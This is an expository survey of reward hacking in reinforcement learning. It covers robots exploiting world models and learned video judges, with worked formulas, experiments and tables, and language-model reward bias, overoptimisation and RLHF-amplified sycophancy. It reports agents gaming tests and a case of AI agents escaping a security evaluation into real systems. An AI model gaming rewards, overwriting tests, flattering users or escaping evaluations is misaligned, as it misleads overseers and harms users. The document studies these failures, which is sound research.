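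The table gives success rates in per cent. LIBERO is a set of simulated manipulation tasks, while Franka and Piper are real robot arms with three tasks each. WMPO is an earlier method that also trains the policy in a world model.

| | Starting policy | WMPO | WoVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, starting from one demonstration per task | 40.5 | 50.9 | 69.5 |
| LIBERO, starting from all demonstrations | 88.1 | 92.4 | 96.0 |
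| Franka arm | 51.1 | 64.5 | 80.0 |
| Piper arm | 15.5 | 18.9 | 28.9 |

To see what the refitting contributed, Jiang and colleagues trained a version that used the same number of rollouts, 2,500, all from the original policy. It reached 77.5% on two groups of LIBERO tasks, compared with 82.5% for the full method. Increasing the number of original-policy rollouts from 1,500 to 2,500 had added only 1.7 points. Without the late starting frames, the method reached 79.7%. Both measures help, but most of the improvement over the starting policy's 50% remains when either one is removed.

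The training curves also show exploitation developing. Before the refit, success inside the world model could keep rising while success in the environment it was supposed to imitate lagged behind. After the refit, the two agreed better. The "real" environment in these tests was LIBERO, which is itself a simulator, so the tests measure errors relative to another simulator, not to physics. The results on the two robot arms are better evidence that the gains carry over to hardware.

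Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, leave the world model as it is and reduce the reward for rollouts that look unreliable. They trained a second network to give each eight-frame piece of generated video a hallucination score H, from 0 for reliable to 1 for badly wrong. The reward R then becomes

(1 − αH) · R,

where α sets the strength of the penalty. To get training examples for the scorer, the researchers fed recorded actions into the world model and compared the generated video with what the camera had really seen. The comparison combined visual content, depth, motion and image quality.

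In a test on 50 video clips labelled by people, the scorer was given pairs of one hallucinated clip and one without hallucination. It ranked the hallucinated clip as worse about 94% of the time. A measure of image quality alone did so only 31% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A sharp, realistic picture therefore doesn't indicate that the physics is right.

HaWMPO raised average success on three groups of LIBERO tasks from 48.7% to 63.7%. WoVR reached 60.9%, but Chen and colleagues had left out its refitting step, so this comparison does not show that HaWMPO beats the full method. On a real G1 robot, HaWMPO succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, against 27 for the starting policy and 29 for WoVR. On one group of tasks, adding the penalty at α = 0.3 lowered success from 64.0% to 61.6%, though a stronger penalty (α = 1) raised it to 66.2%.

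The formula has a weakness when α is small. The training algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward and divides by the spread of rewards in the group. Suppose only one rollout in the group earns any reward, and its success is a complete hallucination. With α = 0.3, its reward falls from 1 to 0.7, but dividing by the spread cancels the reduction, so the update reinforces the rollout as strongly as it would without the penalty. The penalty has an effect only when the group also contains successes that look more reliable, and these are scarce early in training on a hard task. The hallucination score is another learned proxy, and a policy could learn to produce hallucinations that the scorer misses.

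### When a wrong model ranks policies wrongly

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) asks whether a sufficiently good world model could rule out exploits altogether. Let J_T(π) be the average total reward of policy π in an environment that behaves according to model T. Two models T and T′ are exploitable, for a given task and set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

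J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π).

In the G1 case, T would be reality and T′ the unpatched world model. Let π be a policy that sometimes grasps the box and π′ one that adopts a lifting pose beside it. π scores higher than π′ in reality but lower in the world model.

The definition is the one Skalse and colleagues gave for reward hacking, with two models of the environment in place of two rewards. The main theorem is also similar. Suppose the set of policies contains some policy along with every small adjustment of its action probabilities. Then any two models are exploitable unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. This holds even if the set contains only policies close to the best, or only nearly deterministic ones, so better training does not rule out exploitation. The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions,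 which a robot with a camera does not strictly have.

The proof uses small changes to a policy. If a change raises the policy's value under one model and lowers it under the other, the policies before and after the change are an exploitable pair. If no policy has such a change, the two values always rise and fall together, so the models must rank all policies the same way.

The paper also shows formally that any case of model exploitation can be turned into a case of reward hacking. The construction keeps the true environment but replaces the reward with one that is higher for the situations and actions that π′ produces more often than π. This new reward ranks π′ above π, while the true reward ranks π above π′. The reverse conversion is not always possible. For example, if one reward is given for pressing button A and another for pressing button B, whatever the situation, the two rewards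 rank a policy that always presses A and a policy that always presses B in opposite orders. An error in a world model could not reverse the ranking in this way, because under a given reward each of these policies gets the same amount in any environment.

Model exploitation is harder to rule out than reward exploitation in one respect. Skalse and colleagues showed that, under mild conditions, an imperfect but safe proxy reward, such as the cleaning robot's reward for two rooms, always exists for a finite list of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows by counterexample that the equivalent guarantee does not hold for world models.

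The paper does offer a weaker guarantee, which ignores small disagreements. Two models are ε-exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders and each sees a difference of more than ε. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest error in the model's predicted probabilities for any situation and action, from 0 for a perfect model to 1 for a completely wrong prediction. No ε-exploit exists as long as the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of future steps that matter, is at most

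H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

If ε = 1 (the full reward for one step) and the maximum error is 1%, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Reducing the error a hundredfold, to 0.01%, extends it only to 101 steps, so long tasks need extremely accurate models. This is consistent with WoVR's finding that training works better when the model has to predict less of each rollout, although WoVR shortens rollouts by starting them late in the task, not by changing γ.

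The guarantee is of little use for a model like the one for the G1, because δ depends on the worst prediction anywhere. If the model is sure the box is in the hand when it is still on the table, δ is close to 1. The safe horizon then shrinks to about 1 + ε steps, even if every other prediction is perfect. Like the result for reward hacking, the main theorem does not show whether training will ever find the bad pair of policies.

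### Environments made of working software

A coding agent usually trains with working software rather than a simulation. The files, the command line and the program that runs the tests are often of the same kind that the agent will use after release. An agent that learns to overwrite tests in training can overwrite a customer's tests with the same commands.

Such exploits are older than language models. The cases that Lehman and colleagues collected include several from GenProg, a system that repaired faulty programs by evolving them. In one experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct output, which was stored in text files. One candidate deleted these files when it ran. With nothing left to compare, the scoring code gave perfect marks to that program and to all the others in its generation. In another project, researchers limited the processor time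 a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used none.

An exploit of this kind won games in a 1997 student tournament of five-in-a-row, played on an unlimited board. One evolved player opened with a move extremely far away. The opposing programs tried to expand their representation of the board to include it, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match.

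In August 2026, METR reported on OpenAI agents that had escaped a cybersecurity evaluation and broken into another company's systems. METR found that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by learning how the evaluation scored them, more than by stealing the answers. This was task gaming, but the barrier around the evaluation was also software, and the agents affected real systems when they got past it.

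### Does reality filter out exploits?

Simulator exploits that depend on false physics fail on real robots. Twitching creates no energy in real water, and a real box does not fly into an empty hand. These cases suggest that language models have no equivalent check, but the check in robotics is also limited, because somebody has to run the policy on hardware, and the test can be expensive or dangerous. Ibarz and colleagues note that repeated falls quickly damage a walking robot, and a policy that exploits Feldt's overflow could be dangerous to test in a real landing.

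Exploits that rely on accurately simulated physics would also work outside the simulator. A real arm could flip a Lego brick as easily as a simulated one, and the wrong-object failures in *CriticHack* also appeared on a physical robot. Lehman and colleagues describe a robot arm whose gripper the researchers had disabled so that the arm could only push a box. The search found a way to strike the box that forced the gripper open and wedged the box inside.

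Even without a simulator, a search can exploit peculiarities of the hardware and find a solution that would fail elsewhere. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a real chip to tell two electrical signals apart, and it did so perfectly. However, it worked only at the temperature of the laboratory and relied on manufacturing quirks of that particular chip. When Thompson disabled parts that were not connected to the main circuit, the circuit performed worse, apparently because those parts had been influencing it electromagnetically.

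Krakovna and colleagues point out more generally that a simulator bug is one example of a false assumption by the designers. Real systems also contain such assumptions. Someone who trains a system to direct traffic might assume that the routing software has no security holes, and a capable enough system could find one. Moving to the real world can even add exploits, because a system acting in the world might be able to reach the computer that stores its reward, which a policy in a sealed simulation cannot do.

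The second half of the contrast is also too strong, because real use exposes some of the exploits that succeed when coding agents are trained. A program that returns stored answers for the tested inputs will fail as soon as a user enters something else. But the false sign of success remains. When an agent overwrites a customer's tests, they pass, just as they did in training, and the customer has to look beyond the test results to find out that the program does not work. When the G1 tried its exploit on a real table, by contrast, anyone watching could see that its hand was empty.

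## Learned reward models that judge video or text

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every attempt. On real robots, that reward has mostly come from people who label each attempt or from formulas that engineers tune by trial and error. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) argue in *RoboReward* that relying on these methods has severely limited the use of reinforcement learning on real robots. A formula also needs measurements, such as a block's exact position, that a simulator provides but a camera does not. The problem is worse for language models, because nobody has a formula for a helpful answer and one training run can produce far more answers than people could read. Both fields therefore collect a limited number of examples or human judgments, train a network on them and use its scores as the reward.

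### From comparisons of text to a score

Most reward models for text start out as language models. Developers add an output that gives a single number r for a prompt and an answer. They then fit it to pairs of answers in which somebody has marked the better one. The usual formula, according to *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B as

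P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^{−(r_A − r_B)}).

Christiano and colleagues' odds for video clips are the same formula written another way. Equal scores mean a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 means 73% and a lead of 3 means 95%. Training minimises the pairwise logistic loss, which for each pair is

−log P(preferred answer over the other).

The loss is 0.69 when the two answers score equally, 0.05 when the preferred answer scores 3 points higher, and 3.05 when it scores 3 points lower, so the loss is largest when the model confidently ranks the wrong answer higher.

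The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score would change nothing, so a single score has no absolute meaning. The loss also doesn't depend on why people preferred an answer. If people pick the longer answer more than half the time, a network can reduce its loss by giving longer answers higher scores.

### Robometer

A reward model for robots usually has to score an attempt while it is still in progress, because success at the end may be too rare to learn from. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) builds its reward model on Qwen3-VL-4B, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. The reward model takes an instruction and one or two videos, each reduced to eight frames, and produces three outputs.

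The model estimates progress from 0 to 1 after each frame of the first video. In a successful demonstration of T frames, the training target at frame t is t/T. The network spreads its prediction over ten bins, and the estimate is the average of the bin centres, weighted by probability. The model also predicts after each frame whether the task is complete, with a target of 1 for the last frame and 0 for the others. When it has two videos, it predicts which one carries out the instruction better. The training loss is the sum of the progress, success and preference losses. A robot in training receives its reward from the progress and success outputs, whereas a text judge's reward is the score that developers fitted to comparisons.

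Liang and colleagues included comparisons because of failures. Their dataset has more than a million recordings from 21 robot platforms, as well as human videos and simulations. The t/T rule works for a demonstration but not for a robot that drops a marker halfway. It is much easier to say that this attempt is worse than a successful one. No person had to label the pairs, because Liang and colleagues made them in three ways:

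- They paired a failed or partial attempt with a better one at the same task.
- They gave a video the instruction from a different task, set its progress target to 0 throughout, and paired it with a video that did match the instruction.
- They played part of a successful video backwards, so that the robot appeared to undo its work, and set progress targets that fell as it did so.

A network that only counted frames would do badly on the rewound videos, and one that ignored the instruction would do badly on the swapped ones. The fixed length of eight frames also prevents the network from using a video's length as a sign of quality.

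The comparisons improved the network's ranking of attempts in tests on robots and scenes outside the training data. When trained on progress alone, the network gave steadily rising scores along successful videos (a correlation of 0.93 with time), but it ranked failed, partial and successful attempts poorly. Its Kendall coefficient was 0.31, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. Adding comparisons raised the coefficient to 0.54, and adding real failures raised it to 0.64. The correlation along successful videos barely changed, so a test on successes alone would not have shown the improvement.

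In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) relied more heavily on time, labelling frames from 24 data sources only by when they occurred. They trained separate models for progress, completion and comparison. Training raised the rate at which the progress model matched the exact time label only from 13.1% to 13.9%, yet this model improved simulated policies more than the other two did. The labels may explain part of this mismatch, since the time label keeps advancing when a robot pauses to line up its gripper, even though the robot makes no progress.

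### Full marks for a closed drawer

RoboReward, the judge that Lee and colleagues trained, gives one score from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect) at the end of an attempt. Robot datasets consist mostly of successes, so the researchers had to create failures by cutting successful videos short and by having language models write new instructions that the robot in the video had not followed. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot counts as a failure if the instruction is to clean the pot. Without these added failures, the average error of their 4-billion-parameter model rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points.

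Lee and colleagues built a benchmark of 2,831 real-robot attempts with human-checked scores and tested 22 models on it. None was reliable across tasks. The best, RoboReward 8B, was off by 0.67 points on average, but its average error was only 0.10 on one set of pick-and-place tasks and 1.39 on a set in which two arms handled a towel. GPT-5 mini came second, with an average error of 0.69. The general-purpose models tested all date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

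Lee and colleagues then trained a real arm on two tasks, using different sources of reward. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Put toy monkey on towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained on robot data, made errors that a person would catch immediately. In one attempt, the gripper slipped to the right of the handle and the drawer stayed closed, but the model scored the attempt 5 out of 5. When it was prompted to describe the video, its description had the fingers closing around the handle and pulling. It also gave full marks to an attempt in which a monkey was still hanging above the towel. In both cases, its output matched the way such a video usually ends.

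Liang and colleagues compared Robometer with the smaller RoboReward model on another real robot arm. In up to 45 minutes of training, Robometer's rewards raised success from 20% to 85%, while RoboReward's raised it to 55%. They attribute the gap to RoboReward giving the maximum score for unrelated actions, such as picking up the wrong object, which ended attempts early and reinforced the mistake. With 20 trials each, the difference could be chance, but on a two-stage task Robometer reached 70% and RoboReward stayed at 20%. RoboReward's training data had included mismatched instructions, so training a reward model on examples of an error does not necessarily remove it. *CriticHack* found the same wrong-object error in its drawer experiment.

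Reward models that judge video also do worse on tasks where quality depends on fine details. In *Position: Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) tested three earlier robot reward models on pairs of attempts. The models ranked 72–77% of pairs correctly for picking and placing, but only 52–62% for tool use. Guessing would give 50%.

The wording of an instruction can affect a reward model's score as much as the robot's behaviour does. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) scored 2,390 robot attempts under 21,673 paraphrased instructions. Two of these were to pick up a radish and then put it in a bowl, and to put the radish in the bowl after picking it up. The same video scored 1 under one wording and 5 under the other. Rewording an action as a goal, or the reverse, changed the score from failure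 (1 or 2) to success (4 or 5) for 61% of attempts with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 30% with GPT-5.1 and 16% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two RoboReward models did better, at 9% and 11%, but the videos come from RoboReward's own benchmark, which may favour them. Jeung and colleagues did not test Robometer.

Across 11 models, those that contradicted themselves more also made worse choices when picking the best of 20 attempts. Jeung and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B with an extra penalty for scoring paraphrases differently, and its contradiction rate fell from 20% to 6%. RoboReward 4B, which starts from a model of the same family and size, reaches 9% without the penalty, so ordinary training on robot scores may account for most of the improvement.

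A robot cannot rewrite its instruction, so it cannot exploit this weakness directly. But if an engineer happens to choose a wording under which some failures score 5, the robot can exploit those failures throughout the run.

### Longer answers, lists and exclamation marks

A language model, by contrast, writes the text that its judge scores. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes judges that favour long answers even when the extra words add nothing, lists where prose would suit better, and broad statements over specific ones. The paper suggests that the judges came to use length as a proxy for completeness, and that lists were common among the answers people preferred. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* identifies three other features that bias judges: bold text, exclamation marks (as in "Sure!") and the number of paragraphs.

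These preferences are hard to tell apart from good judgment, because thorough answers are often longer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) avoids this difficulty by using school mathematics problems, whose solutions can be made longer or shorter without becoming wrong. An older reward model based on DeBERTa, a small language model, gave higher scores to wordy solutions. Some of the best current models instead penalise wordy solutions, and can score a correct one below a wrong answer.

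*BiasReducer* (2026) uses real human choices instead. Its test set contains pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer, although the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. A judge that always chose the longer answer could look accurate on ordinary pairs but would get all of these wrong.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that when developers remove one bias, such as a preference for length, optimisation shifts to other biases that also correlate with quality. The most likely substitutes for length are confident wording and sycophancy. The paper also cites an experiment in which two corrections weakened the link between length and score but made the judge less accurate overall. On prompts where people preferred the longer answer, the judge's failure rate more than doubled.

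Length bias can come from checklist scoring as well as from human comparisons. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites another experiment in which a judge scored answers against a checklist. Criteria that required something to be present carried 90% of the weight, and longer answers met more of them, so answers grew longer in training.

### Overoptimisation curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when optimisation continues against an imperfect reward model. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its score as the true reward. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of these to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against the small models and tracked the large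 model's score.

They expressed the distance d between the optimised policy and the starting policy as the square root of the KL divergence, the quantity behind the KL penalty. One of their methods was best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The gain in true reward was then

R(d) = d(α − βd).

For reinforcement learning it was

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

In both formulas, α describes the initial benefit of optimisation and β how quickly that benefit fades. With best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^{α/β − 1} and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The reinforcement learning formula does not hold very close to the starting policy. The small model's score keeps rising after the peak, so it cannot be used to detect when the peak has passed.

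Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to results with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion. A KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping early.

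Random noise cannot explain why the true reward falls. Suppose a judge's score is the true reward X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed. For each point gained in score, the expected gain in true reward is

Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If the two variances are equal, half of every gain in reward is real. More noise shrinks that share but never makes it negative, so a fall in true quality requires another kind of error, such as the repeatable errors that made faulty unit tests exploitable.

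Later work has mostly confirmed the curves. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. They used GPT-4's verdicts as the true reward. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

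Gao and colleagues had not found a clear rule for how the curves depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence that developers allow, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K}).

More optimisation helps until K reaches about log M. After that, only more comparisons can raise the limit, which grows slowly, in line with √(log M). Going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons increases √(log M) by about 11%. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, this rule explained 95–99% of the variation in peak reward. Plain log M fitted almost as well, so the slow growth is better established than the square root. As in the 2022 study, a large model stood in for people. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training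 a policy.

### Why an accurate judge can still fail

Developers usually evaluate a reward model by how often it ranks pairs of answers correctly. Fluri and co-authors showed in 2025 that low prediction error does not guarantee a good policy after optimisation. Suppose the starting policy gives a certain bad answer once in 10,000 attempts, and the reward model wrongly gives that answer the highest score but scores every other answer correctly, for an error rate of 0.01%. Best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, will still choose the bad answer 63% of the time when n = 10,000.

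*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that benchmarks test a reward model on a fixed set of answers, while in training it scores only what the current policy produces. If the policy's outputs differ substantially from the benchmark answers, the benchmark result can be misleading. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) adds that accuracy counts all errors equally, although they affect training differently.

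More accurate judges still tend to produce more successful policies. In three simulated robot tasks, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a judge's accuracy and the success of the policy trained with it. This correlation does not show whether a particular judge has an error that a policy will learn to exploit, so some robotics teams retrain their judges on the policy's failures.

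### Camera angles and persuasion

Reward models that judge video and those that judge text are prone to the same kind of shortcut. They can reward elapsed time or length instead of quality, because time passes as a robot completes a task and thorough answers tend to be long. Training on artificial failures helps only if they resemble real ones. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* that physically implausible examples can introduce new flaws for a policy to exploit. For instance, a rewound video of pouring shows water flowing back up into the jug, which would not happen in a real failed attempt.

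Video often leaves out details of the scene that a reward model needs. An arm can block the view, and a picture does not show how firmly a gripper is holding something. Zhang and colleagues note that when a robot has to move several objects, its first and second grasps can look almost identical, so a reward model without memory may give them the same progress score. The meaning of "left" also depends on the point of view, and Lee and colleagues' labelling rules define it from the robot's base, or from the camera if the base is out of sight.

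A reward model that judges text sees the whole answer, but the policy wrote all of it, and it may not be true. A language model can make an answer sound confident just by changing the wording, whereas a robot has to move something to change what the camera records. Engineers can add a camera or change its angle to reveal that a toy is hovering above a towel, but a judge of text needs information from outside the text to detect a false statement in fluent prose.

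## Which exploits grow under optimisation

Reward models make many errors, but training exploits only some of them. Two papers from 2026 use the same formula to work out which, one for language models that agree with false beliefs and the other for robots that open the wrong drawer. The formula needs only the starting policy's rollouts and their rewards, so developers can apply it before training begins.

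### How reward reweights the starting policy

Suppose training looks for the policy π that maximises

E_π[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

This is the average reward minus a KL penalty, where π₀ is the starting policy and the weight β plays the same role as c in the earlier formulas. A smaller β lets the policy move further from π₀, so 1/β measures the strength of optimisation.

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over rollouts y from π. To find the best policy, define

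π*(y) = π₀(y) · e^{r(y)/β} / Z,

where Z is the average of e^{r/β} over the starting policy's rollouts, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Solving this equation for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z.

When this expression replaces r in the objective, the terms containing π₀ cancel. What remains is

β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term is the same for every π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the maximum is at π = π*. The best policy is therefore the starting policy with each rollout's probability multiplied by e^{r/β} and then rescaled.

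Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the starting policy as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a proof for whole sequences of states, which tasks with many steps require. For a robot, the formula is an idealisation, because the policy chooses only the actions and physics partly determines what follows.

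The formula also applies to a class of rollouts, such as all those in which a robot opens the wrong drawer. The new share of the class is its old share times the class's average of e^{r/β}, divided by Z. When optimisation is weak, e^{r/β} is close to 1 + r/β, and the formula simplifies to

new share ≈ old share × [1 + (mean reward of the class − mean reward of all rollouts) / β].

Under weak optimisation, a class of rollouts becomes more common exactly when its mean reward is above the mean for all rollouts. An exploit can therefore become more common even if it scores lower than real successes, because the overall mean is low when a policy mostly fails.

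### A worked example with two drawers

In *CriticHack*'s drawer task, a simulated robot arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer is already partly open. *CriticHack* counts a rollout as a wrong-object failure if the arm fails the task and pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out.

Before reinforcement learning, 17.2% of the policy's 512 rollouts were successes and 14.1% were wrong-object failures. The remaining 68.7% were other failures, most of which made little progress. The reward model Robometer gave successes a mean score of 0.64 and wrong-object failures 0.61. The mean for all rollouts was 0.32, so the other failures averaged about 0.18.

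For simplicity, we assume every rollout earns the mean reward of its class. With 1/β = 2, the factors e^{r/β} are 3.60 for successes, 3.39 for wrong-object failures and 1.43 for other failures. Multiplying them by the starting shares gives 0.619, 0.478 and 0.985, which add up to 2.08. Dividing by this total gives new shares of about 30%, 23% and 47%. The shares of successes and wrong-object failures have both grown by more than half, while the share of other failures has shrunk.

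Stronger optimisation can lead to very different results, depending on which of the two growing classes scores higher. A second starting policy, used on another drawer layout, had already had some training on learned rewards. Robometer gave this policy's wrong-object failures a higher mean score (0.70) than its successes (0.63), while its other failures averaged about 0.13. The table shows the same simplified calculation for both policies, with shares in per cent.

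| Optimisation strength 1/β | First policy: success | First policy: wrong object | Second policy: success | Second policy: wrong object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 17 | 14 | 23 | 17 |
| 2 | 30 | 23 | 36 | 30 |
| 10 | 61 | 37 | 40 | 59 |
| 30 | 75 | 25 | 15 | 85 |

With the first policy, wrong-object failures become more common until the low-scoring failures have almost disappeared. The average reward then rises above 0.61, and successes start to replace the wrong-object failures. With the second policy, success peaks at about 45% and then falls below its starting level, because wrong-object failures now replace successes too. Gao and colleagues measured the same rise and fall with language models.

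Real rewards vary within each class, and the factor e^{r/β} gives more weight to the highest scores as optimisation gets stronger. Under strong optimisation, these scores therefore matter more than the mean. In the study of the second policy, 13 of the 16 rollouts that Robometer scored highest were wrong-object failures.

### When agreeing with the user pays

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, apply the formula to prompts in which a user expresses a false belief. They divide answers into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it. In the notation used above (they write β for the optimisation strength itself), training changes the share of agreeing answers by

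p₁ p₀ (m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where p₁ and p₀ are the starting shares of agreeing and correcting answers, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^{r/β} in each group. If the starting model almost always corrects the user, p₁ is close to zero and little changes, even if the reward favours agreement. Otherwise, weak optimisation increases sycophancy when agreeing answers have the higher mean reward.

Here too, strong optimisation can favour a different behaviour from weak optimisation. Suppose agreeing answers always score 1, while one correction in a hundred scores 10 and the rest score 0. Corrections average only 0.1, so weak optimisation favours agreement. At 1/β = 1, however, the average of e^{r/β} is 2.7 for agreeing answers and 221 for corrections, almost entirely because of the rare correction that scores 10, so optimisation at this strength favours corrections.

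Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap to the raters who compare answers. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can create the gap. For each such pair, they compute the log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)), where P is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer. If the reward model can reproduce the raters' preferences exactly, the average of these log-odds equals the gap in mean reward, so a positive average means the reward favours agreement.

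A reward model can give agreement a lower mean score than correction even when raters prefer agreement most of the time. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but its average log-odds of winning are about −0.09, so its mean score is lower. If the reward model cannot reproduce the preferences exactly, agreement is guaranteed a higher mean score only when its average log-odds are positive by enough to outweigh the model's error.

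Raters may favour agreement because it sounds supportive or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect the second cause matters most when the person who writes the prompt also judges the answers, but they have not tested this. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that systematic rater bias, unlike random error, can persist into the reward model and the policy. Nobody has measured how large that effect is in real RLHF systems.

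To see how common reward gaps are, Shapira and colleagues added a user's doubt or mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure," to factual questions. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, scored the answers. The mean reward was higher for agreement on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and this rate was similar across the three model sizes.

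The researchers then divided the prompts by the direction of this gap and applied best-of-n sampling to a different language model. As n grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward was higher for agreement and fell on the others. This is a weaker test than it sounds, because the researchers used the same reward model to divide the prompts and to choose the answers. Separately, a model trained with the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO was more sycophantic than its starting policy.

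The gaps may partly reflect style, because the instructions that produced the agreeing answers could also have made them more encouraging or more assertive. Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or tone. The three reward models are also small compared with those in many deployed systems.

Preference training can increase sycophancy even when the preference data doesn't favour agreement with the user. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied OLMo-3-7B, a model whose training stages and data are public. After the model answered a question correctly, they had the user object. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% of the time after it. A language model used to check the training pairs detected agreement with the user in 5.9% of the preferred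 answers and 6.4% of the rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, that answer was preferred 10.6% of the time.

Blank and colleagues traced the sycophancy to the models that had written the training answers. In about half of the training pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answer and the smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. In the test where users objected, the larger model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller one. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, and swapping the preferred and rejected labels reduced it to 0.6%.

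This finding is consistent with the reweighting formula. OLMo's preference training used DPO, which relies on the same formula but trains the policy directly on comparisons. The reward is then implicit, and it can favour whatever the preferred model does more often than the rejected one, including behaviour that never appears in the training pairs. The finding shows that checking pairs for biased choices can miss a reward that favours agreement. Blank and colleagues trained only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the explanation may not fully account for sycophancy in larger ones.

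### Training robots on Robometer

*CriticHack* tests the formula on full reinforcement learning. The researchers trained all 252 million parameters of the network that generates the arm's movements for 5,040 rollouts per run, using Robometer's estimate of success at the end of each rollout as the reward. As a control, they trained the same starting policy with the same algorithm and number of rollouts, but the reward was the simulator's exact measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened. They also scored every test rollout with the simulator's data, so Robometer's errors could not affect the scores.

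Over five runs, Robometer training raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-object failures by 10.9 points. Five control runs raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-object failures by 1.6, though the rise in failures could be chance. The difference in wrong-object failures was 9.2 points, with a 95% interval from 5.4 to 13.0. Only the reward differed, so the reward caused the increase.

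The researchers then ran the trained policies on a real Franka arm without further training. They built the drawers at the same scale as in the simulation. They ran 120 trials for the starting policy and 120 for each reward, split across three training runs per reward. The table gives percentages of rollouts.

| Reward in training | Simulation: success | Simulation: wrong object | Franka arm: success | Franka arm: wrong object |
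|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2 | 14.1 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| Robometer | 27.4 | 25.0 | 17.5 | 24.2 |
| RoboReward-8B | 23.1 | 25.7 | – | – |
| Simulator's measurement | 31.1 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 10.0 |

On the real arm, Robometer training nearly tripled wrong-object failures. The failure rate was 14.2 points higher than with the control policies, with a wide interval of about 4 to 25 points.

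Robometer's published training recipe had the same problem. It rewards predicted progress at each step and ends the rollout once the estimated probability of success passes 0.6. In one set of drawer rollouts, 89% of wrong-object failures passed this threshold, compared with 73% of successes. Training on this reward raised wrong-object failures by 11.1 points.

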